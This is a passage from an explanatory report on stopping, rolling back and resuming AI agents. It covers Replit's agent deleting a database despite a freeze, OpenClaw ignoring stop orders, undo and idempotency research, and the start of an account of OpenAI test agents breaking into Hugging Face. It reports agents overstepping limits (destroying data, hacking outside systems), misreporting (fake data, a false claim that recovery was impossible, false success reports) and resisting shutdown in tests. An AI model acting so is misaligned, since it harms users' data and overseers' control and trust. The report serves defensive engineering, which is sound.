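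If a session continues after a rollback, the older harness has to read a log written by the newer one, which may contain tools or fields that the older harness does not recognise. Repairing the software also does not fix earlier work. Code that an agent wrote in early April without access to its own reasoning stayed in the customer's files until someone reviewed it. Resuming an interrupted task safely is a separate problem, and there are experimental systems for it.

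Rollback also requires that the provider still offer the older version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Requests to a retired model return an error. According to OpenAI, its deprecated models keep working until their shutdown date and then stop accepting requests through the standard API.

Anthropic has now retired all five Claude models affected in 2025, most recently Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026. It keeps the weights for the long term, but it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so bringing one back would mean finding servers and loading it again. As an exception, Anthropic still offers Opus 3 to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API, but it has not promised the same for other models.

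The older versions a customer can return to depend on the product line. In early December 2026, a business using Opus 5.5 could choose among four older active Opus versions. Opus 4.5 was also available until 22 January 2027. A business using Haiku 5.5, the newest version in Anthropic's cheapest line, could return only to Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's commitment to keep that model active had expired on 15 October.

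Retirement dates also vary by platform, because partner-operated services such as Bedrock set their own. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Opus 4 on its data platform, more than six weeks before the model retired on Anthropic's API. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date. A fallback plan that only names an older model can therefore stop working without the deployer noticing.

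Even when the older model is still available, the request format may have changed. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects the temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's replies are, for every model. A deployer that tuned this setting for an older model cannot restore that model's old behaviour exactly unless it also goes back to an earlier API version.

### Knight Capital and the danger of mixed versions

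During a gradual rollback, old and new versions run side by side. This may do little harm in a chat, but it is more dangerous when the software takes real-world actions and the two versions interpret the same data differently. Suppose a shop's new harness records refunds in cents and the old one reads them in dollars. If an old server picks up a $40 refund stored as 4000, it pays out $4,000.

Something similar happened to Knight Capital, the trading firm mentioned earlier for its losses in 2012. No AI model was involved, but *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes in unusual detail how a rollback went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

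Knight's router took in customers' large "parent" orders and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg, which was left with no working way to stop sending orders.

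In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme that would open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old, defective function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The flag then activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

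From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders continuously.

Staff tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working properly. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which activated the old Power Peg code on those servers, so they too began to send endless orders.

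In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. O'Brien and colleagues used a figure of $440 million. The SEC found that the mistaken rollback made the problem worse, but did not work out how much of the loss followed it.

According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped new orders regardless of which code each server was running, and staff could then have compared the eight servers while trading was stopped.

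## The database deleted by Replit's coding agent, and what a halted task leaves behind

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while its user had a freeze on all changes in place. Replit's customers build apps by describing them in ordinary language, a practice known as "vibe coding". The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who start software businesses.

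Lemkin posted about the project almost daily, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) collects the posts with their dates. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, then found that the database was gone. It had held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies, according to SaaStr.

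### What Lemkin ordered and what the agent did

The freeze was a written instruction in a project file called replit.md, which told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. According to the agent's own account in Lemkin's screenshots, the database appeared empty, and the agent ran the command "npm run db:push" without asking. In projects like this one, a command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the one defined in the code, which can mean dropping whole tables. Developers run it routinely, and a filter that looked for the word "delete" would probably have let it through.

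The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and they may not match what produced the action. This agent's output was also unreliable in general. Tom's Hardware reported that, before the deletion, the agent had written an apology email at Lemkin's request, and that Lemkin found falsehoods or half-truths in it too.

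Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Some scepticism about the rest of the story is fair. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built test project. Lemkin called it a demo app, though one with real data.

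### What the agent got wrong about recovery

According to the agent, it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked.

Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack noted, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. According to SaaStr, the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent on the project before the deletion. SaaStr's interpretation seems more likely because the rollback succeeded.

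An agent that has made a destructive mistake is a poor source on whether the damage can be repaired. The provider's recovery page or support staff are better sources.

### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin went back to work, and on 20 July he tried another freeze. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and said that the agent broke this one seconds later. The agent also disobeyed an instruction that he said he had given it eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects that instruction with the freeze, while The Register connects it with an order not to invent data, after the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

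The harness gives the model a written freeze as text, alongside the code, the latest error message and the user's newest request, and the model produces its next action from all of it. The action usually fits the instruction, but when it doesn't, the harness still carries it out unless other software blocks it. Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data, and the agent had credentials that could change it. The database received no information about the freeze, so it could not enforce it.

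If Replit had given the agent read-only access, the same command would have returned an error and the data would have survived, whatever the model did. Lemkin had the authority to freeze the project but no setting to enforce the freeze, and Replit controlled the settings. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff could have disconnected the router but lacked guidance on when to do it.

An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until told. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the harness shortens a long history to fit what the model can read at once. The shortened version left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting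 emails.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's messages from the next few minutes. At 6:00 she asked what was going on, at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and terminated it there. It isn't clear whether the harness passed her messages to the model between steps or held them until the task was over, but ending the program worked in either case.

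An agent can also act faster than a person can type. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second, so a person who took 30 seconds to notice and react would have lost about 14,000 files even if the agent had stopped as soon as it was told to.

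In tests, models have interfered with shutdown instructions, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. Telling an agent to stop is still worthwhile because it is quick and often works, but for anything important, the operator should also end the program and cut off its access. An alert alone does neither. During the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents kept running after an alert.

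### What Replit changed

In his post, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also announced separate development and production databases, which Replit had begun to roll out that weekend, and a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risk to their code. According to SaaStr, Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so the agent could suggest a rollback where one was possible.

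Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly. According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent can't modify the production database. Its sessions connect to the development database, and it can see production data only through a read-only copy. Replit applies changes to the production database's structure when the user publishes the app, but it flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

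This protection covers the database that Replit manages. A user can still connect an app to an outside database by storing its address and password in the project, and the agent's access then presumably depends on what that password allows. Another gap was that copies of older apps kept the original's database connection, so both apps and their published versions shared the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the agent deleted Lemkin's database.

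Planning mode is less useful for enforcing a freeze because it only applies while the user stays in it. Replit later launched it as Plan Mode and kept the ordinary Build mode as the default, according to announcements excerpted by the aggregator PulseAugur. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it enforced a freeze.

Separating the development and live databases has made recovery a little more complicated. In 2025 one rollback restored everything, because there was only one database. Now a rollback restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the live data. Replit offers a separate restore for the live database, which by default can return it to any second in the previous seven days. This restore replaces everything in the live database, so a shop that uses it at 16:00 to go back to 14:00 also loses two hours of genuine orders. Replit warns that users can afterwards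 go further back but not forward again.

### A stop that led to a deletion

Lemkin's agent did its damage because nothing stopped it, but Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, lost a database while cleaning up after he stopped an agent partway through a task. He described the sequence in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a *state file*, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without it, Terraform on the new computer started from an empty list and planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He had also turned off the permission prompts, and the agent was already creating the resources by the time he noticed how many there were. He then halted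 the agent.

That left a batch of new resources next to the live ones. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new ones, leave production alone and show him what it would delete first. Meanwhile he copied over the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder, which added the live system to Terraform's list. Because deleting items one at a time was slow, the agent then proposed a single command to destroy everything on that list. Grigorev agreed, unaware that the list had changed. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups.

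Amazon still had a hidden backup, but Grigorev had to buy a more expensive support plan before he could report the problem. Support staff replied within 40 minutes, but making the backup available again took 24 hours. He told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes, and he does not blame the agent, because he approved the command. How well an approval step works depends on how well the approver knows what the command will act on, and that knowledge is often out of date after an interrupted task.

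He has since turned on deletion protection and set up a nightly backup that is independent of both the database and Terraform. He doubts that blocking particular commands would help much, because a capable agent can find another way to the same result. He would prefer that the agent had no access to production, but he has accepted some risk to keep a one-person project simple.

### What a halted agent can leave behind

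The table sorts the leftovers from a halted task by what an operator can do about them. *Restored* means returned to the earlier state. *Offset* means the original action stands, but a *compensating action*, such as a refund after a charge, makes up for it.

| What is left | Example | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Partly written files and records | The agent has changed 6,000 of 10,000 prices | Restored, if a backup or earlier version exists |
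| Locks and open sessions | A lock stops colleagues from editing a shared file | Restored, by closing the session and releasing the lock |
| Live credentials | The agent's key to the customer list still works | Restored, by revoking the key |
| Scheduled jobs and subordinate agents | A clean-up job is due to run at 2:00 | Restored, by cancelling the job before it runs |
| Lost working memory | Nobody knows which customers the agent has already called | Restored from a saved log, otherwise lost |
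| Requests sent but not confirmed | A supplier may have received an order for 500 chairs | Offset, by cancelling or returning the order if it went through |
| Messages that people have read | Customers have seen a confidential price list | Not undone |

Whether the half-changed prices are a problem depends on how the agent wrote them. Many databases can treat a group of changes as one *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent put all 10,000 changes in one transaction, the database discards the first 6,000 when the connection breaks. If it saved them one by one, the shop has a mix of old and new prices, and restoring the old ones depends on a backup that the agent could not reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished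 season, erasing months of work.

Databases usually release their locks when a connection closes. A lock file can outlast the program that created it, and so can a Terraform lock. Someone then has to remove the lock by hand, after checking that no other process is still relying on it.

Changing a database password blocks new connections, but in common systems a session that is already open continues until an operator ends it. The operator also has to deal separately with anything the agent did with a key before it was revoked, any scheduled job that has already run, and any subordinate agent that carried on after its parent stopped. Listing these from the scheduler and the access records is safer than asking the halted agent what it started.

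If the agent stops after sending a request but before receiving a reply, the operator doesn't know whether there is anything to offset. Sending the chair order again could bring 1,000 chairs, so the safe course is to ask the supplier first. Repeating a request is harmless only if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Some payment services make requests idempotent by having the sender attach a unique number to each one, so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats.

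Customers who have seen a leaked price list still know the prices after the company apologises. A company can usefully control actions like this only beforehand, for example by holding outgoing messages until a person approves them.

In May 2026 the US agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents, issued by cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Buyers may find it hard to check how well a product meets these priorities. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in.

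Restoring an agent's memory can lead it to repeat actions it has already taken. According to the database company Neon, Replit's rollback resets the agent's memory to the chosen point so that its behaviour matches the restored code and data. If the agent emailed 200 customers after that point, it will have no memory of the emails and may send them all again. An operator can prevent this by logging outside actions in a record that the rollback does not change. Experimental systems that undo an agent's actions also have to handle this mismatch between the agent's memory and what it has done outside the system.

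## Experimental systems that checkpoint and undo an agent's actions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several prototypes that let an agent stop partway through a task and then either continue safely or undo its work. The prototypes rely heavily on techniques from databases and payment systems, where engineers have dealt with interrupted work for decades.

An invented task shows what each technique contributes. A shop has overcharged 500 customers, and an agent has to refund each of them $40 and then email them about it. When someone halts the agent, it has refunded and emailed 212 customers. It has sent the 213th refund to the payment service but received no reply, and it has not started on the other 287.

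If an operator starts the task again, the agent goes back to the first customer, pays the first 212 refunds a second time, and emails those 212 people again. The duplicate refunds cost the shop $8,480, or $8,520 if the 213th refund also went through the first time.

### A log written before each action

A harness that records an action only after it succeeds would have no record of the 213th refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a design for undoing agents' actions, avoids this gap by logging each tool call as "pending" before running it, then changing the entry to "completed" or "failed" when the result arrives. After the halt, the log would show 212 completed refunds, one pending refund and nothing for the other 287 customers, so the operator would need to investigate only one refund.

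The log has to survive the halt, but in many deployed systems it might not. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and packaged in containers, which hosting platforms treat as disposable. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it when the program restarted, and 41.5% would lose it when the platform replaced the container, as it does in an ordinary update. The researchers got these figures by reading code and configuration files. They also caused such events on 12 of the systems, and 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred.

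### Task checkpoints

A *task checkpoint* is a saved record of an agent's progress that the agent can resume from. It usually includes information that the log doesn't, such as the conversation so far and the agent's position in its plan.

LangGraph saves checkpoints between steps. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent that resumes from a checkpoint keeps everything before it and reruns everything after it, including tool calls. If the refund agent had saved a checkpoint after every 50 customers, it would resume after customer 200 and repeat 12 refunds, and possibly a 13th, at a cost of $480 or $520. CrewAI, another framework, skips any task that its checkpoint lists as completed, which would help here only if the developer had made each refund a separate task.

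*Nexus* (2026) describes a more careful system. On recovery, it reuses the results of completed actions and does not automatically repeat an action whose outcome is uncertain. It would skip the first 212 customers and let a person decide what to do about the 213th.

A framework's checkpoint usually covers only the agent's own records. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that restoring a checkpoint does not undo the commands an agent has run on its computer, and presents a sandbox that restores files and running programs together. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back changes to local files, over 15 trials. Undoing work inside a sandbox is therefore fast, at least in the laboratory, but a sandbox cannot restore records held elsewhere, such as a payment company's records of refunds the agent has issued.

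### Idempotency keys and the uncertain refund

An *idempotency key* is a unique number that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The agent's harness creates a key for the 213th refund, writes it in the log, and sends it with the request. After the restart, the harness sends the same request with the same key. If the service has already paid the refund, it returns the original result. Otherwise, it pays the refund. With keys on all 500 refunds, the harness could restart from the first customer, without checking which ones had been paid, and still pay nobody twice.

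The restarted agent has to use the old key, because the service would treat a request with a new key as a new refund. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) computes each key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so the same request always produces the same key. But if a customer is owed two refunds of $40, the service will pay only one unless the requests differ, such as by order number.

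Another approach is to check the payment history and resend the refund only if it isn't listed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes software that automatically runs this check before every retry. This often works, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one payment.

Suppose the agent checks the history and finds no 213th refund. The request may have been lost or may be waiting in a queue, and the agent can't tell which. Let *T* be the time within which the agent is sure to finish the job if the request was lost, which requires sending the refund again. Let *λ* be the delay before a completed payment appears in the history. If the original request stays in the queue for longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it sends the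 refund again. The original then goes through as well, and the customer receives $80.

Waiting solves this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, *Δ*, and few services publish such a limit. With one, the agent can wait for *Δ* + *λ* before it checks.

Li also ran 25,930 trials with nine models in six simulated services, including billing and email, and compared each result with a ledger of what had happened. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials, because they checked first. When the request was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent received no error to prompt a check.

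Offering a key on every action, with no other change, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Li also tested waiting, using requests that took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through. Software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of trials exactly right and took an average of 49.9 simulated minutes per trial. Software that attached keys automatically got 94% right in 1.5 minutes. When the agent retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, so it seems safer for the harness to assign keys than for the model to do it.

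The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the unkeyed actions that they could look up, but only 13% of those that they couldn't. When they couldn't look an action up, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out, but when they could, they trusted a history that did not yet show the delayed request. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the shop should compare the refunds with its payment records before relying on the agent's summary.

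Sah and colleagues tested how much the timing of a fault matters. They ran each task twice, with and without a fault, to separate failures to recover from tasks the agent couldn't do anyway. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in four multi-step jobs, counting only tasks they could complete without a fault.

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
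|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Keys appear to have helped little here because few of the services accepted them. In a wider test of 12 jobs with lost confirmations, the same two models recovered in 33% of cases when the services handled keys as they normally do. When the researchers added support for keys to every service, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The sample is small, but the difference is large and agrees with Li's results.

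Faults partway through a change are harder to handle. In one job, the version-control program Git left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. In another, the check could not detect a half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. A key cannot repair a half-finished change unless the service can finish it.

### Credentials that expire

The halt might not reach the agent, or a helper agent might have its own access to the payment service. A *time-limited credential* is an access key that expires after a set period, even if nobody revokes it. Suppose the agent pays a refund every two seconds and its credential has five minutes left when the halt fails. It can pay 150 more refunds, worth $6,000, instead of all 287, worth $11,480.

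A credential that lasted 30 seconds would limit the loss to $600, but the harness would have to renew it constantly, and a fault in the renewal service would also stop agents that were working properly. Expiry also does not cancel a request the payment service has already accepted, so the outcome of the 213th refund would remain uncertain. The harness should store credentials separately from checkpoints, because restoring an old checkpoint could otherwise give an agent access that the operator meant to withdraw.

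### Holding back irreversible actions

None of these methods can unsend the 212 emails, so the shop has to control when they go out.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built Atomix, a prototype that sits between an agent and its tools. A developer labels each tool by whether its actions are reversible and groups related actions into a transaction. Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as hotel reservations, immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails. It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, notifies the agent that they are queued, and carries them out only once the transaction is complete and has passed any final check. A developer could presumably require a person's approval at that point.

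What a halt leaves behind depends on the size of the transaction. If each customer is a separate transaction, the halt leaves 212 emails that correctly describe 212 refunds, and no email for the 213th. If all 500 customers are in one transaction, it leaves no emails. That would be better if the refunds turned out to be a mistake, although some customers would already have noticed the money. But sending 500 emails at the end takes time, and a mail server could fail after the 212th. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software in Atomix's position cannot make several outside services act as one.

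The researchers tested the email gate on tasks that went wrong before the message should have been sent, with 100 trials for each of five causes, such as a failed tool or a timeout. Without protection, all 500 unwanted emails went out. A system that relied on undoing actions afterwards sent 400, and one that restarted from checkpoints sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where they were wanted. Two older methods also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix sent 300 of the 500, so its safety depends heavily on developers labeling tools correctly.

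Atomix had no clear advantage over checkpoints when no actions were irreversible. On 30 retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, GPT-4.1 finished 57% cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoints, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the other methods, it finished between 0% and 7% cleanly.

### Undoing completed work in reverse order

Suppose instead that the shop discovered that the 500 customers were never overcharged, so it halted the agent and now wants the 212 refunds back. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard method for this in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about long-running database work. They split a long job into short transactions and paired each one with a compensating action.

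In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) adapted the method to groups of agents. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. In the refund task, which fails at step 213, the system would reverse the refund to customer 212 first and the refund to customer 1 last.

The formula assumes that the failed step had no effect, but the 213th refund may have gone through. The payment history might not show a refund still in transit. The shop could get a definite answer by resending the request with the same key, and then reverse all 213 refunds. This might issue a refund only to reverse it, but it avoids missing one.

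Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a flight and then a taxi to meet it should cancel the taxi first. The refunds to different customers do not depend on each other, so their order makes little difference. But each customer's email came after the refund, so reversing the order means sending the correction before taking the money back, which gives the customer some warning.

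A compensating action can also fail. Some customers will have cancelled their cards, and the shop may need permission to charge the rest. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* treats any tool without a listed compensating action as having no side effects. An email tool would often have none listed, so the system would wrongly treat its messages as harmless.

Before these systems, *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting people check a language model's actions afterwards and reverse them, instead of approving everything in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) still identified rollback as the largest gap between its proposed design and the software companies use. One difficulty is that agents may work on the same records. If one agent issues a refund and a second agent reduces the customer's loyalty credit because of it, reversing only the refund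 leaves the account wrong.

The clearest evidence that undo helps comes from repairing cloud systems, where most actions are reversible. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults. Before each attempt, it records the cloud system's current state. It then allows up to 20 commands and scores the result by counting alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, an undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the most recent. STRATUS rejects actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

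STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved two when allowed only one attempt and three when allowed to retry without undo, so most of the benefit of retrying came from starting each attempt in a clean state. The sample was small, and the cloud systems were simulated. STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time, and its guarantee depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly. Its rule against irreversible actions would stop the refund agent from sending any email.

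### Asking the agent to repair its own mistake

Instead of restoring a checkpoint, an operator could ask the agent to clean up after itself. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well that works. The researchers collected 129 real mistakes from agents' attempts at tasks such as customer service and managing personal apps, saved the state just after each one, and had 12 models continue from there with four levels of help.

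The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help, and in 27% when given a description of the mistake and guidance on repairing it. Full recovery was a demanding standard, because the agent had to correct the mistake, finish the task and, in tasks with a user, tell the user what had gone wrong. Fifteen of the mistakes were also provably impossible to fix, and the researchers could not determine whether another 57 could be fixed.

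Ordinary measures of success missed many of the failures. In the personal-app tasks, 84 runs passed the original test, but 40 of them left the mistake uncorrected, including some duplicate payments. A few models corrected the mistake and later undid the correction. If an agent had paid 212 refunds twice, it would be unwise to let it handle the repair without someone checking the payments.

### Immediate halt or drain

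An *immediate halt* ends the agent's program at once, while a *drain* refuses new work but lets the agent finish its current step. In the refund task, a drain would have let the agent wait a few seconds for the reply about customer 213, then stopped it before customer 214.

How much work a drain allows to finish depends on what counts as a step. If the agent had submitted the refunds as a single batch, finishing the step would mean paying the remaining 287, worth $11,480, even if the money was going to a thief.

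The choice matters more when a stop reaches every customer at once, as the government-ordered shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. If a provider has 100,000 active sessions and 2% are partway through changing something, an immediate halt leaves about 2,000 actions with an unknown outcome. Investigating them by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 167 hours, spread over many customers. Where the services accept keys, the harnesses can instead repeat the requests safely when the operator allows them to resume.

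A drain avoids most of that work but gives harmful agents more time to act. If 100 of the sessions are doing damage and each acts every two seconds, a three-minute drain would allow 9,000 more harmful actions.

The 2% is only an assumption, but a low share of sessions in the middle of a write is plausible. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in real use and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools, and the rest waiting, for instance for a person's approval. Most sessions can therefore be stopped fairly safely at any given moment, if the operator preserves their sandboxes.

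An operator who orders a drain, which lets running work finish before shutdown, may get an immediate halt anyway. LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker, which many companies use to run containers, by default kills a program ten seconds after signaling it to stop. In all eight deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could check for this conflict, the platform would cut the drain short.

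Combining the two methods seems better for most stops. The operator immediately blocks every new action but keeps the harness running briefly to receive replies to requests it has already sent. The refund agent could then learn what happened to customer 213's refund but could not pay customer 214. This does not help if the harmful request is already in transit. The operator then has to ask the receiving service to cancel it.

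*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a race between a stop order and any tools, retries and helper agents starting at the same moment. A harness that checks for a stop order only once per step can let another tool call through, so it should check before every tool call and every request to the model. The paper also requires the harness to withdraw open requests for approval, so that no one can click "approve" on an old message after the stop. In tests of the paper's own harness, one stop test failed once in ten runs for no identified reason, and the program sometimes crashed after stopping correctly, which skipped its clean-up.

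Shutting off a model's servers does not end the tool calls an agent has already made (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every task an agent delegates so that helper agents that are still running can be found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of repairing the damage to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which could be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

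### Resuming after the pause

Resuming a task, like restarting a model, needs its own authorisation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety tests for agents, includes scenarios in which an operator interrupts a task. An agent passes if it holds or cancels pending actions, saves its progress and waits for explicit permission to resume. It fails if it acknowledges the stop but carries on, or assumes the stop is over.

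Even with permission, the agent may be working from an outdated plan. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound checkpoint can still contain a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. If the refund task is paused for two days, a clerk may have refunded some of the 287 remaining customers by hand. Idempotency keys would not stop the agent from refunding them again, because the clerk's refunds would have different keys or none. The agent has to recheck each customer's balance before paying.

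A long pause can also make the keys ineffective. A payment service may keep its record of old keys for only a limited time, after which it would treat the 213th refund as new. Sah and colleagues did not test this because their simulated services kept keys in memory only for the length of one run. Approvals can go out of date too. A manager who approved $20,000 in refunds on Monday may not have the budget on Wednesday, so an approval should have an expiry date, after which the harness should ask again.

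Resuming a task may not restore all of its parts. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), resuming a Claude Code session did not restore the team's helper agents as of July 2026. The lead agent could try to message helpers that no longer existed, and the user then had to tell it to create new ones.

After a rollback or a shutdown, a different model may have to finish the task. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model continues another's work, using 500 coding problems and 58,000 runs. Each pair consisted of a cheaper model and a stronger one from the same company, either Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol.

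When the stronger model took over with the full history, it closed 47% of the quality gap between the two models for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair. When it received only the edited files, it closed 64% and 84%. For the Claude pair, continuing with the full history cost $1.61 per problem, while starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more problems. This is probably because the stronger model followed the weaker one's mistakes.

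The result was the opposite when the cheaper model took over. It kept 50% of the stronger model's advantage for Claude and 79% for GPT with the full history, compared with 28% and 53% without it. Handing over to a cheaper model is probably the more relevant case for an emergency stop, because the fallback is often older or weaker.

Keeping the history is also risky if the operator stopped the first model for bad behaviour. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) proposes that a new model may pick up the old one's reasoning patterns and ways of using tools from the inherited history. The new model may also misread the old one's notes, for example by taking "pending" to mean that a refund has not been sent.

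Starting again was reasonable in the coding tests because the only cost was computing. The refund agent's successor can't do that safely without keys. *Do Not Restart* (2026) separates the progress a successor must preserve from the work still open, and relies on trusted receipts to establish what has already happened. For the refund task, the operator could give the new model the payment service's receipts for the first 212 customers, settle the 213th separately, and provide a fresh list of which of the remaining 287 are still owed money. The new model would not need to see the old one's reasoning.

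## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Every method of safely halting an agent starts with someone ordering the halt. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not begin to stop them until six days after the break-in ended. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes it as the first confirmed public case of AI models breaking into an outsider's systems on their own from start to finish.

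The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test internally to measure its models' hacking ability, with some of the safeguards it uses for customers turned off. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. These shares come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by two employees of METR, a research non-profit, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The review also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal server that OpenAI had set up to supply software packages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

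### The decisions before the breach

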